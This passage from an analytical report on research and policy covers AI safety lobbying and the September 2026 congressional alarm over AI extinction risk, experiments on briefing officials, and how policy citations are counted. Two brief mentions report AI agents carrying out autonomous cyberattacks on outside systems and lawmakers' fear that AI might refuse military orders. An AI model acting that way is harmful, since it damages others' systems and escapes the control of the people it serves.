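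Philanthropists had been preparing people to work on the problem. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within a year and a half. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, paid many of the student leaders. The groups taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI companies and nonprofits.

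*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, describes a loose lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta and supported by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that strict AI rules would hand America's lead to China, and some important members of Congress toned down their early warnings.

The clearest route from research to law was in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency from AI companies, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the way California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. One of its thirteen authors, Mariano-Florentino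 Cuéllar, co-led the expert group, so the paper is well informed about the law but not disinterested.

Campaigners meanwhile went directly to national politicians. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In the report, the group also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

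Those figures come from the group itself and mostly count its activities. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment, compares the group with eight other British campaigns, mostly on climate and the environment, and rates its work as highly cost-effective for anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously. But it compares how quickly the campaigns recruited politicians, who may never change a policy.

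Other groups focused on the public. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided there was plenty of research but too few people to explain it. By April 2026 he had appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in an AI documentary trailer with 5.8 million YouTube views (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, Public First Action started a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

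Some members of Congress were already worried about AI. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable that April that "took a turn toward the existential". The fears raised there included chatbots that handle sensitive government data, fake pornography and AI systems that might refuse military orders on moral grounds, so not all the members were worried about extinction.

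### The September alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, posted on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had given up his equity in the company to speak out. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

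People outside the laboratories understood such numbers differently from the researchers who used them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a researcher may say "10%" to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. The confusion probably helped the warning spread, but CSER's advice to explain what an estimate means would have been useful.

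Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. They disagreed about what to do:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

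The Republican leadership was in no hurry to act, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. Solender found that many Democrats planned to deal with the issue in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump was not worried about extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

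Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

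On 16 September, eight days after the post, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance left of a law before the elections. Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass a narrow kill-switch bill by unanimous consent because he considered anything larger impossible. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the main bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, but no agreed proposal was ready.

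Alarm about AI brought together people who agreed on little else. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington on 15 September. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). An alliance that broad attracts attention easily but has trouble agreeing on a bill.

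### Was it the post or the groundwork?

Coxon's post clearly affected the timing, since members of Congress responded to it by name within days. But a warning from insiders was not enough by itself. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings before, and the 2023 statement had far more famous signatories, yet neither had caused a similar reaction.

In the meantime, AI agents had also broken into outside computer systems, according to Reuters, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gives such attacks as a reason for Congress's attention. OpenAI also contacted congressional offices on 9 September, the day after the post, and urged them to act.

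In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suspected the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending investors' money very fast and would be under less pressure if both agreed to slow down. They thought Congress should use existing laws instead of panicking. A financial motive could explain why executives welcomed regulation, but not why a researcher would give up his shares.

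In a more hostile account, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his resignation was part of an organised media strategy. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. Belonging to a network does not prove a plan, and Goertzel's claim of coordination remains unproven. If it were true, the post would be part of the groundwork, but that would not affect whether the warning was correct.

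Some of the proposals came from earlier groundwork. Lieu's bill already existed, and Axios had reported Sanders's plan for a ban on 3 September, five days before the post. Advocates had also spent a year explaining the subject to congressional offices. ControlAI says it had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. These offices probably reacted faster because of the briefings, though nobody has compared them with offices that weren't briefed.

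ControlAI asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Sanders proposed one, but the bills with the most detailed support by December were about evaluations, licences and the power to block a model. This is partial evidence that ControlAI's briefings were not the main cause of the bills, because a ban should have featured more prominently if they had been. The demand for a ban may still have made a licence look moderate, and a search for matching text would not detect that influence.

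Most plausibly, the cyberattacks and the campaigns made Congress ready to react, and the post determined when it did. Without Coxon, some other event might well have had a similar effect within months. For an evaluator, the post therefore matters mainly because it brought action forward, and even that depends on whether any lasting policy follows.

### What governments and companies had done by December

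The quickest result came from the White House. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

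The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on a timetable. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on the most advanced models.

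| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Law, a year older than the alarm |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary |
| 3 December 2026 | Safety teams, auditors and plans for technical controls by 31 December; minimum standards and, if possible, board reviews by 31 January | Voluntary |
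| December 2026 | FRONTIER Act: a federal regulator, with no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act: a licence before a company can release an advanced model | Proposed |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The accord is an outcome, because six companies made commitments they had not made together before. It is unclear how much the accord adds. OpenAI and Anthropic already had internal safety teams, so promising to have them may change little at those two firms. An outside auditor with access to unreleased models could matter more, and anyone can check in January whether each company has hired one.

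None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the Senate's September draft would have. Hashim and colleagues saw this as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. But the bills had different authors, and Democrats had won control of Congress in the meantime, so the difference may be due more to the election than to a change of mind. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim considered far too slow for this technology.

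### Remedies, costs, opponents and experts

| Case | Clarity of the remedy | Cost | Organised opposition | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Find 90% of the objects above a stated size | About $300 million over 25 years for the 1992 plan; over $1 billion for the new space telescope | Very little | High |
| Nuclear winter | Reduce arsenals, by a disputed amount | Little money, but governments feared for their security | Defence establishments | Low on how severe the cooling would be |
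| Mirror bacteria | Don't build them | Small so far: some research nobody will do | Little; some chemists fear wider restrictions | High on the danger, lower on where to draw the line |
| AI | Many competing proposals | Possibly very large, for companies and for national power | Strong and well funded | Low |

On AI, the opposition had money and political support. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) reported tens of millions of dollars of election spending for and against AI. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traced the backing of several groups to people close to Anthropic. The field had relied on a few donors to pay for years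 of preparation, and that dependence now gave its critics an easy argument.

Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Experts also disagreed about the danger, so a minister could find a respectable source for almost any policy. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball dismissed extinction as a story that the industry had imposed, while an AI worker whom Kaste interviewed put the chance of doom at around 50%.

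Asteroid researchers faced an easier task in all four respects, and they got the most concrete result. The search was also cheap enough for one country to pay for most of it, although everyone benefits. This avoided the problem in the earlier £1 billion example, where each government waits for the others to pay.

Comparing the two asteroid goals is more useful than comparing asteroids with AI, because the two goals had more in common. For both, the remedy was clear, most experts agreed and almost nobody objected. Astronomers reached the 1998 goal with existing telescopes and a few million dollars a year, but the 2005 goal needed new instruments that Congress didn't fund for years. This suggests that cost matters even when there is little opposition, and that a target set in law can have little effect without funding.

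Reagan and Gorbachev took nuclear winter seriously even though experts disagreed about it, but the disagreement probably made it easier for Weinberger to keep his policies.

### What four cases cannot prove

Like CSER's guide, this set of cases leaves out the failures. If clear, cheap remedies were just as common among warnings that no government noticed, we could learn little from the success of the asteroid search about why research influences policy.

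Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. If each of the four factors is either high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. The factors also tend to occur together. An expensive remedy attracts opponents, who have a reason to publicise any disagreement among experts. So AI legislation's slow progress in Congress could be due to the cost, the lobbying, the disagreement or the election calendar.

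The cases are not fully independent either. Turco's team built on the asteroid work, and the mirror-life scientists deliberately followed Asilomar's example. The cases are also at different stages. The asteroid case covers 46 years and the mirror-life case only two, and the three AI bills were new in December 2026. In 1982, two years after the Alvarez paper, the asteroid case would have looked like a failure.

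A few cases can still disprove a universal rule. For example, an international body took up the warning about mirror bacteria before anyone had been harmed, so researchers do not always need a disaster to be heard. To learn how often that happens, someone could trace what governments did about every danger in an old survey of the field, such as Rees's 2003 book.

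## Experiments on policymakers

Case histories cannot show what a politician would have done without the research, because nobody can rerun the event. An experiment gets closer by comparing politicians or officials who were randomly chosen to get a briefing with others who were not. If the groups are large, they should be similar apart from the briefing, including in how keen, well staffed or already convinced their members are. If they later behave differently, the cause is either the briefing or luck, and statisticians can estimate how big a difference luck would produce.

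The experiments so far suggest that research can change what officials do, at least when the change is cheap and within their power. None of the experiments described here tested a proposal to reduce global catastrophic risk.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of a meeting

Researchers can choose at random whom to invite to a meeting, but they cannot make anyone attend. Suppose a group picks 1,000 of 2,000 local authorities at random and offers each a meeting about stockpiling masks for a pandemic, and 400 accept. A year later, 340 of the 1,000 invited authorities have a stockpile, compared with 300 of the 1,000 uninvited ones. The offer therefore raised the share with a stockpile by 4 percentage points.

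If the offer alone changed nothing, the 600 authorities that declined did what they would have done anyway. All 40 extra stockpiles must then come from the 400 that accepted, so the meeting raised their share by 10 points:

effect of the meeting = effect of the offer ÷ share who accepted = 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points

A funder deciding whether to pay for a programme of invitations needs the 4-point figure, because many of the people invited will always decline. Researchers can use the 10-point figure to see what a meeting achieves, but only among authorities willing to have one.

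The calculation fails if the offer itself has an effect. For example, the invitation might include a summary that persuades 12 of the 600 that declined to buy masks. That leaves 28 extra stockpiles among the 400 that met the researchers, so the meeting's effect is only 7 points.

The authorities that accepted the meeting were probably keener from the start than those that declined, so comparing the two groups would overstate the meeting's effect. Suppose 36% of those that accepted would have had a stockpile anyway, compared with 26% of those that declined. If the meeting raises the 36% to 46%, its real effect is 10 points, but the comparison gives 20. A research group makes a similar mistake if it counts how many of its contacts later acted and takes credit for all of them.

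### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from an experiment in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained without jargon that earlier trials, two of them in Latin America, had found that such letters work.

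About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, about 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about 4 points per invitation, as in the stockpile example.

The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The offer may also have had a small effect on invited mayors who did not attend, because the researchers emailed them a link to the written briefing, though few clicked on it.

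Hjort and colleagues measured whether municipalities used the letters, which is much closer to policy impact than whether mayors liked the session. Mayors and finance staff gave similar answers, so mayors exaggerating is unlikely to explain the result. The session also had no effect on electronic purchasing, which it didn't cover. This is what Weiss called problem-solving, since the mayors wanted more revenue and researchers told them about a way to get it.

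It is less clear that the evidence persuaded the mayors. Some may only have needed to learn that reminder letters existed, and others might have followed a trusted organisation's recommendation without seeing any research. Hjort and colleagues could have checked this by giving a third group the recommendation without the research.

### Researchers and congressional offices

CSER's researchers recommend long relationships with policymakers, and an experiment in the US Congress tested a similar approach, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. This programme asks congressional staff what evidence they need and then introduces them to trained researchers. A pilot looked promising, but according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, it did not provide enough evidence that the programme improved the use of research,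 so the developers ran a randomised trial.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a control group that received publicly available resources. All the work concerned children and families. About six months later, staff in the programme valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues. They did not value it any more as a direct basis for policy or as support for an argument.

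Crowley and colleagues also report that 23.3% more of the programme's offices than of the control offices introduced a child or family bill containing research language. The two groups had not differed in this way in the six months before the trial.

However, a bill counted even if it only called for a new study, and the trial did not show that the bills were better or that Congress passed them. With only 48 offices in each group, luck alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about a third of the time, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The people who ran the trial also had a stake in the programme, though they could not easily influence which words appeared in a public bill.

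The trial also randomised 226 researchers. Those who received only conventional training did less policy work as the months passed, while those in the programme kept it up. For a research centre whose staff lose interest in policy after each grant, this effect may be as useful as the one on Congress.

### Stories and statistics

Many guides tell researchers to use stories. The most relevant test of that advice, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), is about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story and others expert information, and the emails were randomly varied to stress either competition or ethics. A control group received information only about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked on a link to further material,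 or registered for or attended a webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 5% of the control offices had responded, a 34% increase would mean that 6.7% responded to stories. According to the two researchers' summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Offices responded equally to economic and ethical messages, and those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more.

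Other experiments have tested which emails catch politicians' attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials that each sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use to policymakers who already championed the subject. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports a test that sent emails about childhood adversity to 6,509 US state legislators. Local economic figures made Democrats more likely to open the emails but had no such effect on Republicans.

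Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Politicians can open an email without agreeing with it, so a story could do well in an experiment that counts clicks and still reduce support for the proposal. A frightening story about catastrophic risk is very likely to get attention, so researchers who want to use one should test whether readers support the policy afterwards.

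### How officials read uncertain results

Officials who accept evidence may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. In the main exercise, participants estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw two more results, chosen at random to be better or worse than they expected, and estimated again.

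People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to the confidence interval, the range that shows how precise a result is. Vivalt and Coville calculated how these two biases would affect a typical respondent's estimate after six studies. The respondent would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for someone who weighed the same evidence correctly. The respondent would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

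Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence, so researchers who brief officials may well have the same biases as the officials.

The tendency to favour good news may not be universal. Hjort and colleagues looked for it in a separate experiment, in which 764 Brazilian officials saw results from preschool programmes, and did not find it. These officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study's results, and about three quarters changed their beliefs after seeing them. They gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, officials should have given a study in Colombia about 11 times as much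 weight, relative to their earlier opinion, as a smaller one in Jamaica, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

This is a serious problem for research on global catastrophic risk. If a briefing puts the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 1%, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 5%, an official may remember the 1% and forget the range. In its guide, CSER tells researchers to explain their uncertainty, but these experiments suggest that printing a range beside the number will not be enough to convey it.

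Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of its confidence interval. Reporting the sample size helps with studies of school enrolment, but an estimate of extinction risk has no sample size. Researchers could instead report how much experts disagree, or which assumption would change the estimate most, but they would need to test whether officials understand this information better than confidence intervals.

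Officials did respond to uncertainty when they had to divide real money. In another part of the study, Vivalt and Coville asked respondents to split a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choices. Respondents who saw imprecise results gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Asking officials a question such as "How would you split the budget?" may therefore help them understand a range better.

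### Why cities dropped letters that worked

Even a government that has tested a policy itself may not keep it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. The cities had worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve letters and emails, for example so that more people pay fines on time. City staff had helped design the new versions, and lawyers and managers had usually approved them. The cities later used the tested versions in only 27% of cases.

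The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to do harm. Adoption depended far more on whether the city was already sending something similar. Cities adopted the new version after 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter or email, but after only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one. Experts had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

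Nobody randomly assigned trials to use existing letters, so this part of the study is weaker evidence than an experiment. Departments that already sent letters might have been better run. But DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap between trials in the same city, and think the main cause is inertia. Sending an existing letter is already part of somebody's job, while a new letter needs a new routine. The cities that dropped new letters mostly sent nothing in their place.

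DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees said it would help a lot if their leaders made the changes a priority, and that stronger evidence and simple reminders would help least.

Research groups that work on catastrophic risk should therefore look for a procedure they can amend. For example, having existing laboratory safety inspectors ask about near misses would probably be easier than setting up a new inspectorate. In one of Hilton's successes in Britain, the government only had to extend the period covered by its existing risk assessment. But easy amendments may be too small for the danger. A group that wants a new institution should plan from the beginning who will run it and who will pay for it.

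### Nuclear weapons and AI

Experiments closer to catastrophic risk have begun to appear, but they test opinions about hypothetical decisions. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes one with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Participants read realistic scenarios about nuclear strikes, in which the researchers varied the level of public support. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports that public support made policymakers significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country without them, and that it also affected whether they thought leaders would order a strike.

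This suggests that researchers may influence policy indirectly, by changing public opinion and therefore what officials will accept. Such influence could make the world more dangerous as well as safer, since in this case public support made officials more willing to use nuclear weapons. However, questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the newest experiment on AI, a December 2025 survey of citizens in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. The survey asked about policies whose features varied at random. Citizens generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international action to national action.

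Elected politicians may take notice of such results, but researchers cannot assume that officials share the public's views. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments with the American public and with US military officers and strategists. The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. An argument for AI safety that persuades citizens could likewise have little effect on officials in a defence ministry, so researchers would have to test it on them as well.

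### From tax letters to catastrophes

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy and not obviously controversial. Little of this is true of the laboratory licences in the earlier example.

| | Tax reminders in Brazil | Licences for dangerous laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Inspectors every year, plus delays for scientists |
| Evidence that the policy works | Several randomised trials | Accident records and argument |
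| Who has to agree | Mainly the mayor | Ministers, the treasury and Parliament |
| Benefit to the politician | More revenue, probably within one term | Possibly none that anyone can see |
| Effect of one country acting alone | The full benefit | Risky work may move abroad |

A single briefing would probably do much less for licences than the session in Brazil did for tax letters, because a minister who believes the research can still lose the argument with the treasury. But there are two reasons for some optimism. Many mayors had little to learn, since almost a third of the uninvited municipalities were already using reminders, whereas a minister may never have heard of the danger from a laboratory. Researchers can also work with a ministry for years, much longer than the 45-minute session the mayors attended.

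The results probably apply best to small measures that one official can approve, such as a spare stock of masks or a new question on a form that laboratories already complete. They provide little evidence about treaties. The longest follow-up of a randomised briefing in these studies was two years, which is too short for the advocacy coalitions Sabatier describes to change their beliefs, or for research to gradually change how policymakers think about a problem, which Weiss calls enlightenment.

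An experiment large enough to fill the gap may be impossible. Suppose a programme of invitations would raise the share of offices that adopt a policy from 30% to 34%, as in the stockpile example. Researchers would need about 4,300 offices to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance, but Congress has only 535 voting members. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and there is only one World Health Organization, so researchers who want to influence them have no control group.

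This also means a lack of experimental proof should not count heavily against work on treaties. A programme that raised the chance of a good treaty by one percentage point could be worth far more than the letters in Brazil, even though no experiment would detect its effect.

Groups that approach many politicians could learn more by randomizing whom they brief first. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign statement by February 2026. Anyone can check who signed, but the total doesn't show how many would have signed after a short email. A campaign with 500 politicians left to approach could randomly choose 250 to brief first, then compare signatures between the two halves before contacting the rest. If 10% of the first half had signed and only 2% of the second, chance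 would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Researchers who can reach only a few policymakers can randomise which topics they brief each one on, instead of which policymakers they brief. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer met about 75 legislators in a southern US state and briefed each on four bills drawn at random from a list of 16. Every legislator got something useful, and Zelizer could compare support across about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 900 without. A research centre with only a few dozen contacts in Parliament could do the same with a list of modest proposals on pandemics, AI and nuclear risk.

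## Counting citations and politicians' statements

Counting takes much less work than running an experiment, and one person with a database can cover thousands of papers or every member of Congress. Some counts measure how often policy documents cite a piece of research, and others measure how many politicians have said they take a danger seriously. Both kinds of count can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's influence.

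### How Overton links papers to policy documents

Overton, a London company, launched its index of policy documents in 2019. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) explain how it finds citations (Adie works for the company). Software downloads public documents from the websites of governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. It searches each text for anything that looks like a reference, then checks for a matching publication in Crossref, a register of academic work. If there is a match, Overton records the publication's DOI, a permanent identifying code, and counts one policy citation for it.

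Overton defines a policy document as anything written mainly for or by policymakers and published by a policy-focused organisation. A think tank's report therefore counts as much as a minister's white paper. A document also counts the same whether it follows a paper's advice or cites the paper to reject it.

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed all of the roughly 17.5 million documents in Overton's index as of June 2025. Overton had detected academic references in 7.7% of them. Governments published 86% of the documents, but 4.7% of government documents cited any academic work, compared with 21% of those from international bodies and 31% of those from think tanks. Think tanks don't make policy, but a research group that wants more policy citations will find them most easily there.

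### What the database misses

Overton covers only what organisations publish, so it misses confidential advice, such as CSER's assessment of emerging threats for the Cabinet Office. It also misses research that officials use without citing. Murat and colleagues suggest that government documents may cite so little research either because officials seldom use it or because they leave it out of the final text. They recommend interviews to find out which, since the citation count is the same in both cases.

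*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) explains that a cited publication also needs a DOI to count as academic. Much of the work on global catastrophic risk is published as reports, consultation replies and blog posts, many of which have no DOI. Overton separately counts references from one policy document to another, but only if both are in its index.

Overton's coverage is uneven across countries and languages. The United States accounts for 40% of its documents, and English-language documents contain 83% of the academic references. Overton's software works best on Western styles of reference, so it often misses citations in Chinese and Japanese documents. This is a serious gap for research on AI or nuclear weapons, because a paper that changed a Chinese regulation might have no policy citations in Overton.

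Citation rates also depend on the subject. Murat and colleagues found that policy documents about health, the environment and the economy cite research relatively often, while those about politics and law seldom do. Documents about war are more likely to cite other policy documents than academic papers. A paper on nuclear strategy will therefore probably receive fewer policy citations than an equally influential paper on pandemics, so a centre that works on both should not use them to compare its teams' performance.

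Szomszor and Adie tested the database against researchers' own reports of policy influence, using 67,702 British grants that began between 2014 and 2020. The correlation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so citations accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in reported influence. The correlation was 0.98 in mechanical engineering but below 0.3 in 39 other subjects. Researchers' reports are hardly a reliable standard either, so a low correlation could be due to flaws in either measure.

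They also report that citations correlate with REF impact scores in some disciplines. This is weaker evidence that citations measure impact than it seems, because universities often quote policy citations in their case studies, so the panels that gave the scores had already seen some of the citations in the database.

### Most papers are never cited in policy

Climate research is a useful baseline because it has clearly influenced governments. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx, 2015) looked for 191,276 papers on climate change in an earlier database run by the company Altmetric. Policy documents had mentioned only 2,341 (1.2%) of them, most just once.

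More than half of the mentions came from two bodies, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. A ministry that relies on an IPCC summary does not need to cite the thousands of papers behind it. Many of the other 98.8% of papers may have contributed to policy in this way, which would fit Weiss's idea of enlightenment.

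Baselines are comparable only within one database. Murat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Altmetric found policy mentions for 0.32% of 11.3 million papers in all subjects, so climate papers were about four times as likely as the average paper to be mentioned. But by December 2020, policy documents in Overton had cited nearly 5% of the publications with a DOI in Scopus, a large academic database. Much of the roughly fifteenfold difference between the two general figures probably comes from Overton's wider coverage rather than from a rise in policymakers' use of research.

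Cambridge listed two policy citations for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is more than most research receives. Szomszor and Adie found that among papers from 2010 to 2014 with any policy citations, 58% had only one and 3.4% had ten or more.

Small research groups also have to allow for luck. Suppose a centre publishes 20 papers a year and policy documents eventually cite 5% of such papers. On average, one of the 20 will be cited, but there is a 36% chance that none will and about an 8% chance that three or more will. A director who praised the team after a year with three and criticised it after a year with none could easily be responding to chance.

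### Experts who cite their own papers

The people who write a policy document often wrote the research it cites. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (Tomokiyo, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2025) examines the WHO's air quality guideline, which experts developed between 2016 and 2021. The guideline cites 183 academic papers. Its own experts wrote 101 of these, or 55%, whereas self-citations typically make up about 16% of references in academic papers. The experts' past co-authors wrote another 65, and only three papers came from researchers with no traceable connection to the experts.

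This isn't necessarily improper. The WHO presumably wanted leading specialists, who would have written much of the best research, and some of them had the job of reviewing the evidence. The experts had written 49% of the cited papers that predated the project and 60% of the later ones. Tomokiyo and colleagues call this increase significant, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

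They also compared 101 of the experts with similar researchers who had not worked on the guideline. For each expert, they found the 20 outsiders whose papers were closest in subject, then chose the one with the most similar publication and citation record up to 2015. The two groups started level, but the experts were clearly ahead in citations from international bodies by 2020 and in academic citations by 2022.

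Influence and citations can therefore increase each other. A body invites well-known researchers to write a guideline, the guideline cites their work, and the added citations make them an obvious choice for the next committee. The comparison supports only one step of this loop, the rise in citations after people take part. Even that is uncertain, because the WHO may have chosen people whose careers were already advancing quickly, which might not show in their records up to 2015.

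Self-citation in policy documents could be more common in research on global catastrophic risk, where an international body has only a handful of centres to ask for help. CSER, for example, co-wrote two publications with the WHO. If an evaluator counted those publications' references to CSER's papers as policy impact, part of the total would be self-citation.

This can distort a count considerably. In an invented example, a centre has published ten papers on laboratory safety. In its second year it opens a policy unit, which produces six briefings that each cite five of the papers. A UN agency also asks two of the centre's researchers to write a chapter of a report.

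| Who wrote the citing document | Citations in year 1 | Citations in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials | 4 | 4 |
| The centre's policy unit | 0 | 30 |
| The centre's researchers, for the UN agency | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 42 |

The total has risen more than tenfold, but officials cite the centre as often as before. The invitation from the UN agency is a real outcome, because an outside body chose the centre's researchers for the job. An evaluator should record it once, as an invitation, and leave out the eight citations.

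A count can also fall while influence grows. Suppose the health ministry turns the centre's main paper into official guidance. Later documents will probably cite the guidance instead, so the paper will get few new citations just as inspectors start to apply its ideas.

### Grading members of Congress

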